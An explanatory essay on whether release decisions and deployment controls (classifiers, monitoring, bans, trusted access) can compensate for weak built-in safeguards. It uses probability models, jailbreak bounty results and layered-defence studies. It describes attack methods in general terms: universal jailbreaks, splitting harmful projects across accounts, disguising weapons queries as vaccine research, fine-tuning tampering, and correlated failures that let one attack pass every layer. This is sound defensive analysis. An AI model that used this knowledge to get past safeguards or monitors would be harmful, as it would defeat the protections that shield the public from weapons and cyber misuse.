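# Can release decisions and deployment controls make up for weak safeguards in an AI model?

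## What can a developer do to stop a model being misused?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code and other material on request. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets by training it on very large collections of text. A model that helps a student with chemistry homework can also help someone write fraudulent emails, break into a company's network or plan work on a biological weapon.

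Developers can build protections into a model's weights, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests or by removing dangerous material from its training data. These protections are called *built-in safeguards*. *Deployment controls* are protections the operator applies from outside the running model, such as filters, identity checks, monitoring, bans, and usage policies. The *release decision* is the choice of who gets a model, when, and in what form. The options range from keeping the model inside the company to publishing its weights so that anyone can run and alter it on their own hardware (*open weights*). Most developers combine several of these measures, and laws may add obligations. The whole combination, meant to keep the risk acceptable, is called a *governance package*.

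### Misuse and misusers

Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm, which excludes accidents and damage that a model does without anyone asking for it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that misuse for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is already well documented, though figures on how common it is remain poor. The strictest protections guard against rarer and more severe harms, chiefly biological and chemical weapons and attacks on critical computer systems.

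*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post about one of the company's most capable models, defines significant uplift strictly, as capabilities that a malicious actor could not find anywhere else. A model that repeats a textbook gives almost no uplift to someone who can borrow the book from a library. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can accumulate into a large one.

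Uplift also depends on how skilled the malicious user is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, links the "High" level of biological risk to a novice pursuing a known pathogen and the "Critical" level to an expert pursuing a novel one. Skilled criminals already know how to break into systems and want to do it faster or more cheaply, so for cyberattacks OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort needed for an intrusion.

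A state-backed team has staff, money and patience. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that built an elaborate system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in the autumn of 2025. Anthropic points to a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A control that stops a novice may delay such a team by only an afternoon, so a claim that a protection works means little unless it specifies which misusers the protection works against.

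None of these people has to state a purpose. Much of the relevant work is *dual-use*, meaning that the same steps serve good ends and bad ones. Anthropic's examples from medicine are live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the high blood pressure drug captopril, whose developers isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In computer security, a defender often has to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it. A request for help with such work may look identical whether it comes from a hospital or a weapons programme, and Anthropic expects sophisticated actors to exploit this. A harmful project can also consist of steps that are each permissible, spread over many sessions and accounts, so OpenAI assesses cyber risk at the level of the whole operation or campaign.

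### The path of one request

A hosted model runs on the company's computers, and the user sees only its answers. Suppose a user asks such a model why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. OpenAI says it restricts this kind of help, but a vaccine researcher might well ask the same question.

The earliest protection is to filter the training data. Developers can use keyword lists or automated tools to remove material such as detailed protocols for engineering pathogens, so that the model never learns it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by an industry body of leading AI developers, identifies two limits to filtering. Removing everything risky would also remove much of what makes a model useful in medicine, and a model can sometimes develop a dangerous ability from harmless material. At the time, developers relied more on protections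 that act after deployment.

A model that knows the answer may still decline to give it. In refusal training, the developer shows the model examples of requests it should decline and rewards it for declining them. On OpenAI's own tests, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe replies to severe biology requests and 0.970 for dual-use ones, which presumably include the virus question. Those tests measure ordinary refusal behaviour. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a *universal jailbreak* unblocks a whole class of harmful tasks. OpenAI thinks any model of this kind probably has some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

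OpenAI runs *classifiers* alongside the model. These are smaller AI systems that screen requests or answers and block or reroute those they flag as dangerous. A fast classifier checks whether the conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model that OpenAI has trained to reason about its safety rules sorts the answer into a threat category and blocks it if that category is high-risk. For higher-risk uses, another classifier reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it writes. If their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the service pauses the answer while a separate check inspects the content, then either resumes the answer or ends it.

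When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Anthropic instead sends the request to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities. With this *fallback*, the user still gets an answer, but a less expert one. On its Opus 5 and 5.5 models, Anthropic checks everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so an attached document could trigger the switch even if the typed question looked innocent. Anthropic says a block on Fable 5 can come either before or after the model starts to answer.

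The response also depends on the user's account. *Trusted access* means giving verified users a version of a model with fewer restrictions. If the virus question comes from a life-sciences organisation that OpenAI has vetted, the service may answer it, but OpenAI still monitors use and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. For high-risk accounts, OpenAI can switch on a second, stricter refusal boundary that it has trained into Astra, so that the model declines a wider range of dual-use questions.

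OpenAI can also review conversations later. Accounts that cross set risk thresholds go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, who can look for a pattern that no single message reveals, such as repeated attempts to obtain usable laboratory instructions. OpenAI may then add monitoring, tighten the account's filters, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. When people use the model through another firm's app, that firm can attach an identifier to each user's traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off everyone else. Human reviewers handle ambiguous cases better than software, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, but they are slow, and reading customers' conversations intrudes on privacy. Some customers have a *zero data retention* agreement, under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers,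 so reviewers have little to examine later.

OpenAI's case for so many layers depends on a guess that someone attempting biological misuse would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. Each step is another chance to refuse, block or ban, so the company worries less about a single bad answer getting through. It also trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to share the same weaknesses. How independently the layers actually fail has to be tested.

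### What sits in the model and what sits around it

Companies tend to blur the line between a model's own safeguards and deployment controls. Anthropic announced its August 2026 changes as an improvement to "Fable 5's biology safeguards", but it describes rewriting the rules for a separate classifier and then retraining that classifier, which is a deployment control.

If a stranger copies a model's weights onto their own computer, the copy keeps its refusal training, at least until the stranger alters the model. It also keeps the gaps that data filtering left in its knowledge. The classifiers, account checks and ban list remain on the company's servers. Even a classifier that reads the model's activations is separate software, which the stranger has no reason to install. Astra's stricter refusal boundary depends on both the weights, which contain the behaviour, and OpenAI's account system,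 which is needed to turn it on.

Bengio and colleagues also distinguish safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from external ones that monitor and control a system in use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) distinguishes model-level from system-level measures and adds a societal level for protections outside the AI system.

The Forum also sorts protections into five types by what they do, and this list is the closest thing the industry has to a shared vocabulary. *Capability limitation* tries to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model through data filtering or "unlearning". Unlearning suppresses knowledge after training, but others can often reverse it with modest effort. *Behavioural alignment* leaves the knowledge in place and trains the model not to use it for harm. *Detection and intervention* covers classifiers, monitoring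 and human review. *Access control* covers identity checks, tiers of access, staged rollouts and limits on which outside systems a model can interact with. *Ecosystem support* means helping other people defend themselves, for instance by sharing intelligence with companies that make DNA to order and screen orders for dangerous sequences.

Capability limitation and behavioural alignment are built-in safeguards. Detection is a deployment control, and access control includes both deployment controls and release decisions. The Forum does not assume that all four must be present. It suggests that monitoring could in some cases replace refusals, since a malicious user may learn from an open refusal to try something less visible.

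### From internal use to open weights

The modern argument about release began with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced that the company would withhold the full model because of concerns about malicious use, and would release a much smaller version instead. OpenAI released four sizes over nine months, each larger than the last. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explained that this *staged release* was meant to leave time between versions to study risks and benefits. Larger language models already existed by the time OpenAI published the largest version, with its weights. The company went ahead with the last stage partly to give others a test case of the whole process. It was a mild test,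 since the delay allowed time for study but the full model was still published.

A later attempt went worse. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights afterwards, but someone leaked them 12 days after the service began.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that because model weights are both information and a tool, a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. He thought developers were wrong to focus on which information to publish. He compared his approach to a keycard that opens only some rooms of a building. Withholding pieces of information works much less well, because no amount of information allows a user to do only good things. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft worried would produce offensive output. Microsoft published the model without the last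 piece of code needed to generate text. Users either could not run it at all or found substitute code online and could use the model without restriction.

*Structured access*, in Shevlane's sense, is a controlled interaction that stops people from using a system harmfully and from getting round the restrictions by modifying or rebuilding it. It therefore needs both use controls and controls on modification and reproduction. Use controls govern who may do what with the system, and can be technical or procedural. For example, a developer who does not want a model to make medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, or could vet users and reject those who plan to use it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls protect the use controls. Anthropic's classifier against *distillation*, the practice of training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities,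 is a current example. Shevlane's early example of structured access was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through a web page or a programming interface (API). A developer that hosts its model can also withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Shevlane answered the complaint that structured access concentrates power in a few companies by saying that governments or other bodies could make the access decisions.

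*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. More open releases make outside audits and research easier but control harder. At several of these levels, developers can also limit access to approved users, but those users can share passwords or pass on the files. Solaiman reviewed releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that large companies had moved towards closed releases after GPT-2, especially for their more powerful models.

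Bengio and colleagues give a newer version of the range. With access for selected partners added, it looks like this:

| Release option | What outsiders get | Example | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing directly | Google's Flamingo | Change or stop anything |
| Selected partners | Use of a hosted model by approved groups | Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions at first | Watch a small group closely, withdraw access |
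| Hosted access | An app or API open to customers | Midjourney v7, Claude 4 | Filter, monitor, ban, update the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Further training of a variant on the company's servers | GPT-5 | All of that, and screen the training data |
| Open weights | A copy of the model | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 | Publish a new version and hope people adopt it |

Internal use carries risk too, and OpenAI's rules required safeguards for Astra even inside the company. OpenAI encrypted the stored copies of the model, initially restricted its use, and ran monitoring that could page staff to stop a task. It planned to let a group of outside testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work first, and then to extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

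Hosted fine-tuning is risky because customers can use it for *tampering*, which means altering a model's weights, usually by further training, so that its built-in safeguards stop working. The Frontier Model Forum reports that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to do this. A host can at least inspect the customer's data and compare the model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning, whereas nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public.

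Release decisions and deployment controls can also substitute for each other. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its biology classifier could not yet tell dangerous questions from harmless ones with much precision. The company could have delayed the release, by its estimate for weeks or months, but instead released the model with almost all biology questions blocked and narrowed the block later. Most users got Fable 5 sooner, but professional biologists were still waiting in August 2026 because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to fall back to Opus 5.

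## Why would outside controls depend on how robust the model is?

Anthropic's wide biology block on Fable 5 was worth having only if users could not talk their way past it. Otherwise, it would have inconvenienced honest biologists without stopping anyone else. A model is *robust* when people who try hard to get harmful answers out of it rarely succeed. According to the dependence argument, access limits, monitoring and usage policies lose most of their effect when a model is not robust, so a developer cannot use them to make up for weak safeguards.

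### The dependence argument

Monitoring is more likely to catch misuse in time if the model refuses the first request. A person who wants help with an attack and is refused has to reword the request, break it into pieces or start again. This takes time and leaves failed attempts that a reviewer or an automated system can find. If the model answers the first request, the only evidence is one conversation, which may look like ordinary work. The company may still notice that conversation later, but by then the user has the answer.

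Access tiers have a similar weakness when only safeguards separate them. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Vetting keeps strangers away from Mythos 5, but a stranger who gets past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards has much of what the vetted defenders have. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next pair of models, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026).

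Anthropic seems to reason the same way. It had withheld an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. When it launched Fable 5, it said it had spent months improving the safeguards and that they were "now robust enough for a general release" (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, 2026).

A company can enforce a usage policy only if it can detect breaches and act on them. Anthropic let paying customers opt out of data retention on its earlier models. For Fable 5 it required 30 days of retention, partly to detect new kinds of attack, as iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reported. A written policy may deter a business with a contract and a reputation to lose, but someone planning a crime under a false name has neither.

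In June 2026, Anthropic responded to a US government order to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a reported jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) conceded that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably out of reach for now. The full text, reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), says Anthropic instead aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very difficult to produce, and to monitor closely enough to shut down the ones that work. Under this plan, the monitoring team can keep up only if successful attacks are rare.

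### What a ban can and cannot do

A small probability model makes the argument easier to check. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real service. Suppose each attempt to get a harmful answer succeeds with probability *q*, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability *d*. An attempt can then end in success (probability *q*), in a ban (probability (1 − *q*)*d*), or in a failure that nobody acts on. After a failure of the last kind the attacker is back at the start and tries again, so what matters is whether success or a ban comes first. One account succeeds before a ban with probability

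*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*)

and an attacker who keeps opening new accounts loses (1 − *q*)*d* / *q* of them, on average, for each success.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds (*q*) | Chance that a failure leads to a ban (*d*) | Chance that one account succeeds before a ban | Accounts lost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 50 |
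| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 |

Better monitoring does little to protect the weakest model. Raising *d* from 0.05 to 0.9 still leaves the attacker with a 53% chance of success, because half of all attackers succeed on the first try, before they have any failures to detect. Even if every failure led to a ban, the attacker's chance would fall only to *q*, which is 50%. For the most robust model, the same improvement in monitoring cuts the chance from about 2% to about 0.1%.

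That 2% understates the risk, because a banned user may open another account. With 50 fresh accounts, and *d* back at 0.05, the chance that at least one succeeds against the robust model is about 0.63. Robustness has raised the number of accounts an attacker needs from very few to about 50, and whether this deters anyone depends on how hard accounts are to get. The robust model also depends on outside controls, because if the company never banned anybody, a patient attacker would beat it too, after a thousand attempts on average.

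Several of the model's assumptions are wrong in ways that matter:

- **Every attempt has the same chance.** Real attackers learn from their failures. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak goes from a very low *q* to a very high one, and can pass the method on.
- **Bans are immediate.** If a ban arrives a hundred attempts late, those extra attempts alone have almost a 10% chance of success at *q* = 0.001.
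- **The company can choose *d* freely.** Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions and would sometimes catch harmless requests. A company that banned nine in ten accounts after a single block would throw out honest customers along with attackers, so a realistic *d* for one failure is probably low.
- **One success is enough.** OpenAI expects a biological attacker to need help over many steps. If a project takes ten harmful answers and *d* is 0.05, one account gets all ten 61% of the time at *q* = 0.5, but only about 2% of the time at *q* = 0.1.

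The last assumption weakens the dependence argument the most. When harm takes many steps, bans can help even if the model is only moderately robust, but they can't help when a single answer is enough to cause the harm.

The timing of a control also matters. A classifier that stops an answer before the user sees it lowers *q*, just as a refusal does. If a model complies with half of all harmful requests and a filter catches 99% of those answers, *q* for the whole service is 0.005. Banning the user an hour later doesn't change *q*. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it added a classifier that blocks the technique behind the government's order in over 99% of cases. That change lowered *q* for one technique, but it doesn't show how well the service resists others.

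The argument that outside controls depend on the model's robustness is therefore too broad. Monitoring, bans and policies do depend on a safeguard that stops most harmful answers before users receive them, but that safeguard need not be in the model's weights.

### When several layers fail together

Most developers hope to reach a low *q* by stacking protections so that one can fail without disaster, a strategy known as *defence in depth*. If three layers each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, their miss rates multiply, so only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. Advice to add layers is far more common than estimates of their value, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

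Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the benefit of combining protections depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Ten protections that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail on the same occasions, which is no better than having a single protection. Dung and Mai were writing about methods for making AI systems behave as intended, but the same arithmetic applies to misuse. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a weaker method that fails on different occasions from the others to a stronger one that fails on the same occasions.

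The layers of protection around a language model can fail together in obvious ways. Suppose someone disguises a weapons question as vaccine research. The same words may go to the model, the classifier and the human reviewer, and a disguise that gets past one may get past all three. A stolen login from a vetted laboratory could do even more damage, because it passes the identity check, comes with looser filters, and makes the traffic look to the monitoring team like a trusted customer's.

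Using AI systems to check other AI systems adds another risk. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models make more similar errors as they become more capable.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this on checks that approve or block an AI agent's actions before they run, such as a command to delete a database. The test set had 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a check should block. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their errors were independent, together they would have missed 1.1%, but they missed 5.2%. Adding the second judge therefore halved the failures instead of cutting them about tenfold. An AI judge paired with a list of fixed rules missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% predicted for independent errors.

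The rules only match patterns in the text of the action, so they made different mistakes from the judges. A layer's performance by itself poorly predicted how much it added to the stack. When Yang added more rules, the rule list alone missed a fifth fewer actions, but it caught nothing that a set of three AI judges had let through. The tests included no attacker who adapted to these checks, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

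Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use adaptive attacks. They put seven protections around Vicuna-7B, a small, weakly protected open model from 2023. Without these protections, the attack succeeded on 74% of harmful tasks. A classifier alone reduced this to 3%, another layer alone reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. When Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the classifier and attacked the remaining six layers together, the defense failed about 10 percentage points more often than expected from separate tests of each layer. A developer who tests each layer alone and combines the results will tend to overestimate how well the layers work together.

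Their results give evidence both for and against the dependence argument. Much of the overlap in the layers' failures came from the underlying model, because some harmful tasks were easy to get out of it. Accounting for this removed 71% of the association between the layers' failures, excluding pairs that included the classifier. So a weakness in the model can show up as a weakness in several layers at once. But a single good classifier also provided nearly all the protection for a model that had very little of its own. The classifier did worse against a different kind of attack, which got through 19% of the time with about a thirtieth of the search budget. The models were old and small, so the exact rates may not carry over to current ones.

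Even independent layers of defense are likely to fail if an attacker can try enough times. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts against *n* layers, each of which fails with probability *p*, as 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)^*N*. If three layers each fail one time in ten, an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out that criminals who attack computer systems already accept repeated failure because each attempt costs little, and that AI agents lower that cost further.

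### "AI safety is not a model property"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the search for a robust model is mostly a mistake. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in March 2024, they compared trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Whether a request is harmful depends on its context, which the model usually doesn't have.

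Their main example is phishing, where a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a malicious link. The email may only mention a close deadline and ask the recipient to look at a document. All the harm is in the page behind the link, which the model never processes. To refuse such emails, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all, including honest marketing. Similarly, most questions a bioterrorist would ask are about biology in general. A propagandist could ask only for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards.

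None of these people needs a jailbreak, so perfect jailbreak resistance would not stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of known malicious sites. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user intends.

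Narayanan and Kapoor also disputed the dependence argument directly. They argued that detecting misuse afterwards is technically far easier than building safety into the model. An analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each request alone, can take time over it, and can use a real attack as evidence of what the user intended. If they are right, monitoring does not need a record of refusals, because successful requests leave a record too. They admitted that there was little reliable evidence on how well such monitoring worked, since developers published so little about it.

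They restated the case in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By then they called the limits of model-level protection inherent and unlikely to be fixable, though they granted that refusals hinder casual misusers. The essay also rejects telling the model more about its users as a remedy, because giving it access to people's personal data would violate the security principle that a system should have only the access it needs, and would create new ways to steal the data.

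McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that means particular roads, speed limits and weather. By contrast, safety work on the most capable AI models tends to examine the model before anyone has decided how it will be used.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some protections make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that ruling out either entirely is unhelpful. That seems right, and the examples suggest which protections belong where.

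Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about phishing. In the probability model, *q* is close to 1 for a polite business email, and no developer can lower it without unacceptable drawbacks. The same holds for many projects that consist of ordinary steps. Zhuo and colleagues make this point about filters, which rely on harm being visible in a single prompt or answer. Goemans and colleagues add that outsiders increasingly get new abilities from a model by building tools and software around it, and that its developer may not foresee these abilities when testing it before release. They want governance of these wider systems to complement rules for models, and expect model-level measures to remain important.

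The argument is weaker for requests that few honest people make. Hardly anyone outside a small number of laboratories needs detailed help with making a pathogen more dangerous. Trusted access suits such requests because verifying who the researcher is provides some of the context the model lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this position in a correction to their essay. They write that a model can't tell whether a person in an intimate image has consented, but that refusing all nude images is still a worthwhile tradeoff. The issue then is how much legitimate use a block prevents, and Anthropic accepted that Fable 5's biology block would prevent a lot.

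One of their premises is also weaker now. In 2024 they could argue that a model added little because information on creating pathogens was readily available on the internet. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic now says that models of Fable 5's class can give biological and cybersecurity guidance beyond what people can usually find online. The practical obstacles listed in 2024, such as getting materials and keeping cell cultures alive, remain, but a model that could help people overcome them would add more than one that only repeats information from the web.

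Their claim about monitoring holds up better for some harms than for others. If a fraudster needs to send thousands of messages over several weeks, an analyst who spots the account on the third day prevents most of the damage. But when an attacker needs only one working exploit, the analyst discovers the misuse after it has happened. Like the model, the monitoring team also lacks some context. It sees the account's history, but not the page behind the phishing link or the materials in someone's laboratory. Their argument about context therefore supports defences at the point of attack more strongly than it supports monitoring by the AI company.

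### Controls that do not need a robust model

Some controls, most plainly withholding access, work even if the model answers every harmful question. A person without access can make no attempts, so the value of *q* doesn't matter for them. Anthropic relied on this when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. The control's success then depends on factors such as whether the partners protect their logins, whether thieves can steal the weights, and whether anyone else offers a similar model. Zhuo and colleagues argue that access controls "fall apart once models become widely available".

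Checks on the physical steps of an attack do not depend on the model either. A company that screens DNA orders can refuse a dangerous sequence whether the customer got it from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague. Similarly, an email scanner checks messages the same way whether a person or a model wrote them, and a software patch closes a hole no matter who found it. These defences also work against attacks that use models the developer does not control.

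Outside controls impose burdens of their own, mostly on people who did not build the model. Narayanan and Kapoor say that downstream defences place a great burden on the rest of society, and that developers ought to bear some of it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, but they want governments to use the time to strengthen schools, hospitals, power grids and other poorly defended targets. They also call governments' record on this kind of work underwhelming. A developer that counts on downstream checks to make up for a weak model is relying on institutions it does not run, some of which may not be ready.

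## How much can filters make up for a model that does not refuse reliably?

A filter can stop a harmful answer just as a refusal would, so an operator could add a good filter to a model that does not refuse reliably. This works only if the filter catches nearly all the harmful answers without blocking so many harmless ones that people stop using the service.

### How developers build a classifier

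*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Anthropic, describes one method in detail. The method starts with a *constitution*, a written list of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explaining the properties of household chemicals and blocks help with purifying restricted ones. Anthropic's shorter public account, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the simpler example of allowing a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas.

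The developers then use a language model with no refusal training to write requests and answers for every category on the list. They translate these examples, reword them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add ordinary harmless requests so the training set covers normal use. Finally, they train another language model on the labelled examples to score how likely new text is to be harmful.

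One classifier scores the user's request. A second scores the answer while the main model is still writing it, so the service can stop an answer partway through. If a new threat appears, the developers can edit the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

The operator still has to choose a threshold, the score above which the service refuses or falls back to a weaker model. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. With invented but plausible error rates, three thresholds might work out like this:

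| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 of 100 | 50,000 (5%) | 0.2% |
| Middle | 5 of 100 | 4,000 (0.4%) | 2% |
| Lenient | 20 of 100 | 500 (0.05%) | 14% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one catches four more harmful requests and blocks about 46,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 11,500 for each additional harmful request caught. A company might accept that many wrongly blocked requests to stop someone building a biological weapon, but would be unlikely to do so to stop a rude joke. Even at the lenient threshold, most blocked requests are harmless because harmful ones are so rare.

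Moving a filter's threshold reduces either false alarms or misses but increases the other. A more accurate classifier reduces both. A fallback that gives users a weaker answer instead of none leaves the number of false alarms unchanged but usually makes each one less harmful to the user.

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of filter thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was that the filters could add at most half a percentage point of refusals on a public collection of longer chatbot conversations.

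### The experiments of early 2025

The team first tested a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's current models at the time. Anthropic gave outside testers ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all of them. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None succeeded, even though an answer needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's answer to count. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

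Sharma and colleagues then ran a random tenth of the testers' prompts through different set-ups to see how much each layer contributed. A version of the model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. This rate is low, probably because the testers had reworded their questions until little harm was left in them. Refusal training reduced the rate only to 14%. A filter on requests cut it to 2%, and adding a filter on answers cut it to 0.5%.

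The filters stopped far more than the refusals did, but the 0.5% figure comes from the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version did even better on the same prompts while refusing about 1.7% of traffic. But nobody had designed those prompts to defeat the improved version, so its result is less impressive than it looks.

The team also built a practical filter for chemical weapons and tested it on about 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks. The filter reduced the share that worked from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The filter also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

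An average such as 4.4% can be misleading, because a real attacker keeps the methods that work and drops the rest. Whether one method works repeatedly matters more. The most successful tester of the prototype got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If the steps were independent, someone with a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step would get detailed answers at all ten steps only about 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the same method works at every step.

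In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to find a universal jailbreak. The company set eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer them. For five days nobody got answers to all eight. Then four participants did, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal, and the company paid the four a total of $55,000. HackerOne, the security firm that helped run the contest, confirms these results in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

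The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon can find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, but on a live service it could patch each weakness as it appeared.

### Cheaper filters in 2026

Checking questions and answers separately missed some harmful answers, because they look harmless unless read with the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with one that reads the whole exchange. This took more compute, so they split the work into stages. In the final version, a check on the model's own activations, which takes very little compute, runs on all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. Combining the two stages helps because they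 tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues counted a weakness as serious if one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters, question and answer separate | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
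| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small classifier first | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, activation check first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the lower cost. The final version costs about a fortieth as much to run as the single filter in the second row. Most operators could afford that, so expense is no longer much of a reason to leave a hosted model unfiltered.

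The gain in robustness is less certain. At the older filters' rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four serious weaknesses. Finding only one is encouraging, but it could be luck. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. They had found none in the third version either, but experts outside the bounty programme later broke it with a lot of work and automated tools. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute announced what it believed was the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

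Attacks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions under two attacks of the kind that had worked on the older filters. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. A novice who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one gets much less help from a model in that state. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better attack might reduce accuracy less.

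### What outside testers found

AISI tests companies' safeguards by trying to break them. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, but over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for another model released six months later. A method that was already public worked on the first model, while the second required a new one. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

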